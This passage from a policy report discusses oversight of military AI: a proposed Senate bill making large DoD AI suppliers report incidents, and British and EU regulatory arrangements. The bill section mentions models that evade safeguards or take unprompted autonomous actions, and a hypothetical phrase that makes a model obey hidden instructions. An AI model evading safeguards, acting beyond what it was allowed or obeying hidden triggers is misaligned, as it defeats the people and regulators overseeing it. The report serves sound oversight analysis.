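Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise for lawmakers who fear that detailed rules will go out of date: Congress could write the standards into law but have them expire after a year or two. The department could then regularly complain about what didn't work, and Congress would have to revisit the subject. A short expiry date also makes reversal easier, because opponents only have to wait for the standards to expire.

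### A reporting duty for the largest suppliers

In October 2026 Senator Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill aimed at suppliers. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the DoD would have to tell the department how they protect their models and who has access to them. They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

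A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, and seven days to report a material weakness in a model or worrying behaviour. The seven days start when the company discovers that the issue is material, which gives it some control over when the deadline falls. If its engineers found a phrase that makes the model obey hidden instructions and spent three weeks debating whether this was material, the company would still have seven days to report it after they concluded that it was.

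The threshold would probably cover the big model developers, whose 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each, but not a small firm that makes the vision software in a drone.

Under the bill, the DoD would also learn only what suppliers know. Anthropic could not see how the department used its military model, so it could not have reported that a headquarters was getting bad summaries. The Senate committee's incident repository would record problems that arise in use, so the two proposals depend on each other more than their sponsors have said.

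The defence secretary would write the regulations within 180 days of the bill's passage and would receive the reports. The scheme Vincent describes has no civilian regulator, so although the DoD could hold its suppliers to account, the bill would give nobody else a way to do the same to the DoD. Even so, the DoD would have a chance to act if it learned within a week that its model could be tricked, and it could choose to share the reports with CAISSI.

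### Regulators inside and outside the ministry

Britain relies less on legislation and more on inspectors. The Defence Safety Authority, which has included the Military Aviation Authority since 2015, regulates safety across the armed forces. Its staff belong to the Ministry of Defence but not to the commands they inspect, and they can order a unit to stop a dangerous activity. The Army's Watchkeeper drone entered service years late, partly because it struggled to meet the requirements the aviation authority set after the Nimrod accident.

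The authority that regulates an aircraft also regulates any AI system that flies it. But the authority divides its work by physical hazard, such as aircraft, ships and explosives, so no part of it covers an intelligence assistant. The ministry could fill the gap by giving the authority responsibility for software that informs the use of force. That would be simpler than creating a new body, and the authority's inspectors already know how to challenge a safety case. However, the authority's powers come from a charter that the defence secretary issues, so a later secretary could narrow them without asking Parliament.

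Two civilian regulators have limited statutory powers in British defence. The Health and Safety Executive enforces workplace safety law on the armed forces in Britain. It can't prosecute the Ministry of Defence, which has Crown immunity, but it can issue a formal censure, as it did in 2016 over the deaths of three reservists on a special forces selection march. The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the sites where Britain builds its nuclear warheads but has no authority over their design. A similar division might suit AI. A civilian body with legal powers could inspect the developer and the general model, while a defence regulator inspects the military use. UK AISI has no such powers today.

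Purchasing conditions are weaker in Britain than in the United States. The Ministry of Defence can write its AI directive into a contract and refuse a system that doesn't comply, but British law has no equivalent of the American whistleblower suit, so nobody else can sue if the ministry decides to overlook a breach.

The European Commission, a civilian institution, controls some military funding in the EU. The European Defence Fund's regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over strikes on people. The Commission applies this rule when it selects projects, so it can refuse a military project on grounds that armed forces can't waive. But a government can still pay for such a weapon on its own, and the fund's influence ends when the project does.

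Military aviation offers Europe a more lasting model. National authorities developed common military airworthiness requirements through the European Defence Agency, following the structure of the EU's civil aviation rules. The requirements bind an air force only once its country adopts them, and a national military authority then enforces them. The EU's civil aviation regulator has been working on guidance for machine learning in aircraft since 2021. If that guidance becomes part of civil certification, military authorities could adopt it in the same way, and inspectors who can already ground an aircraft would apply it.
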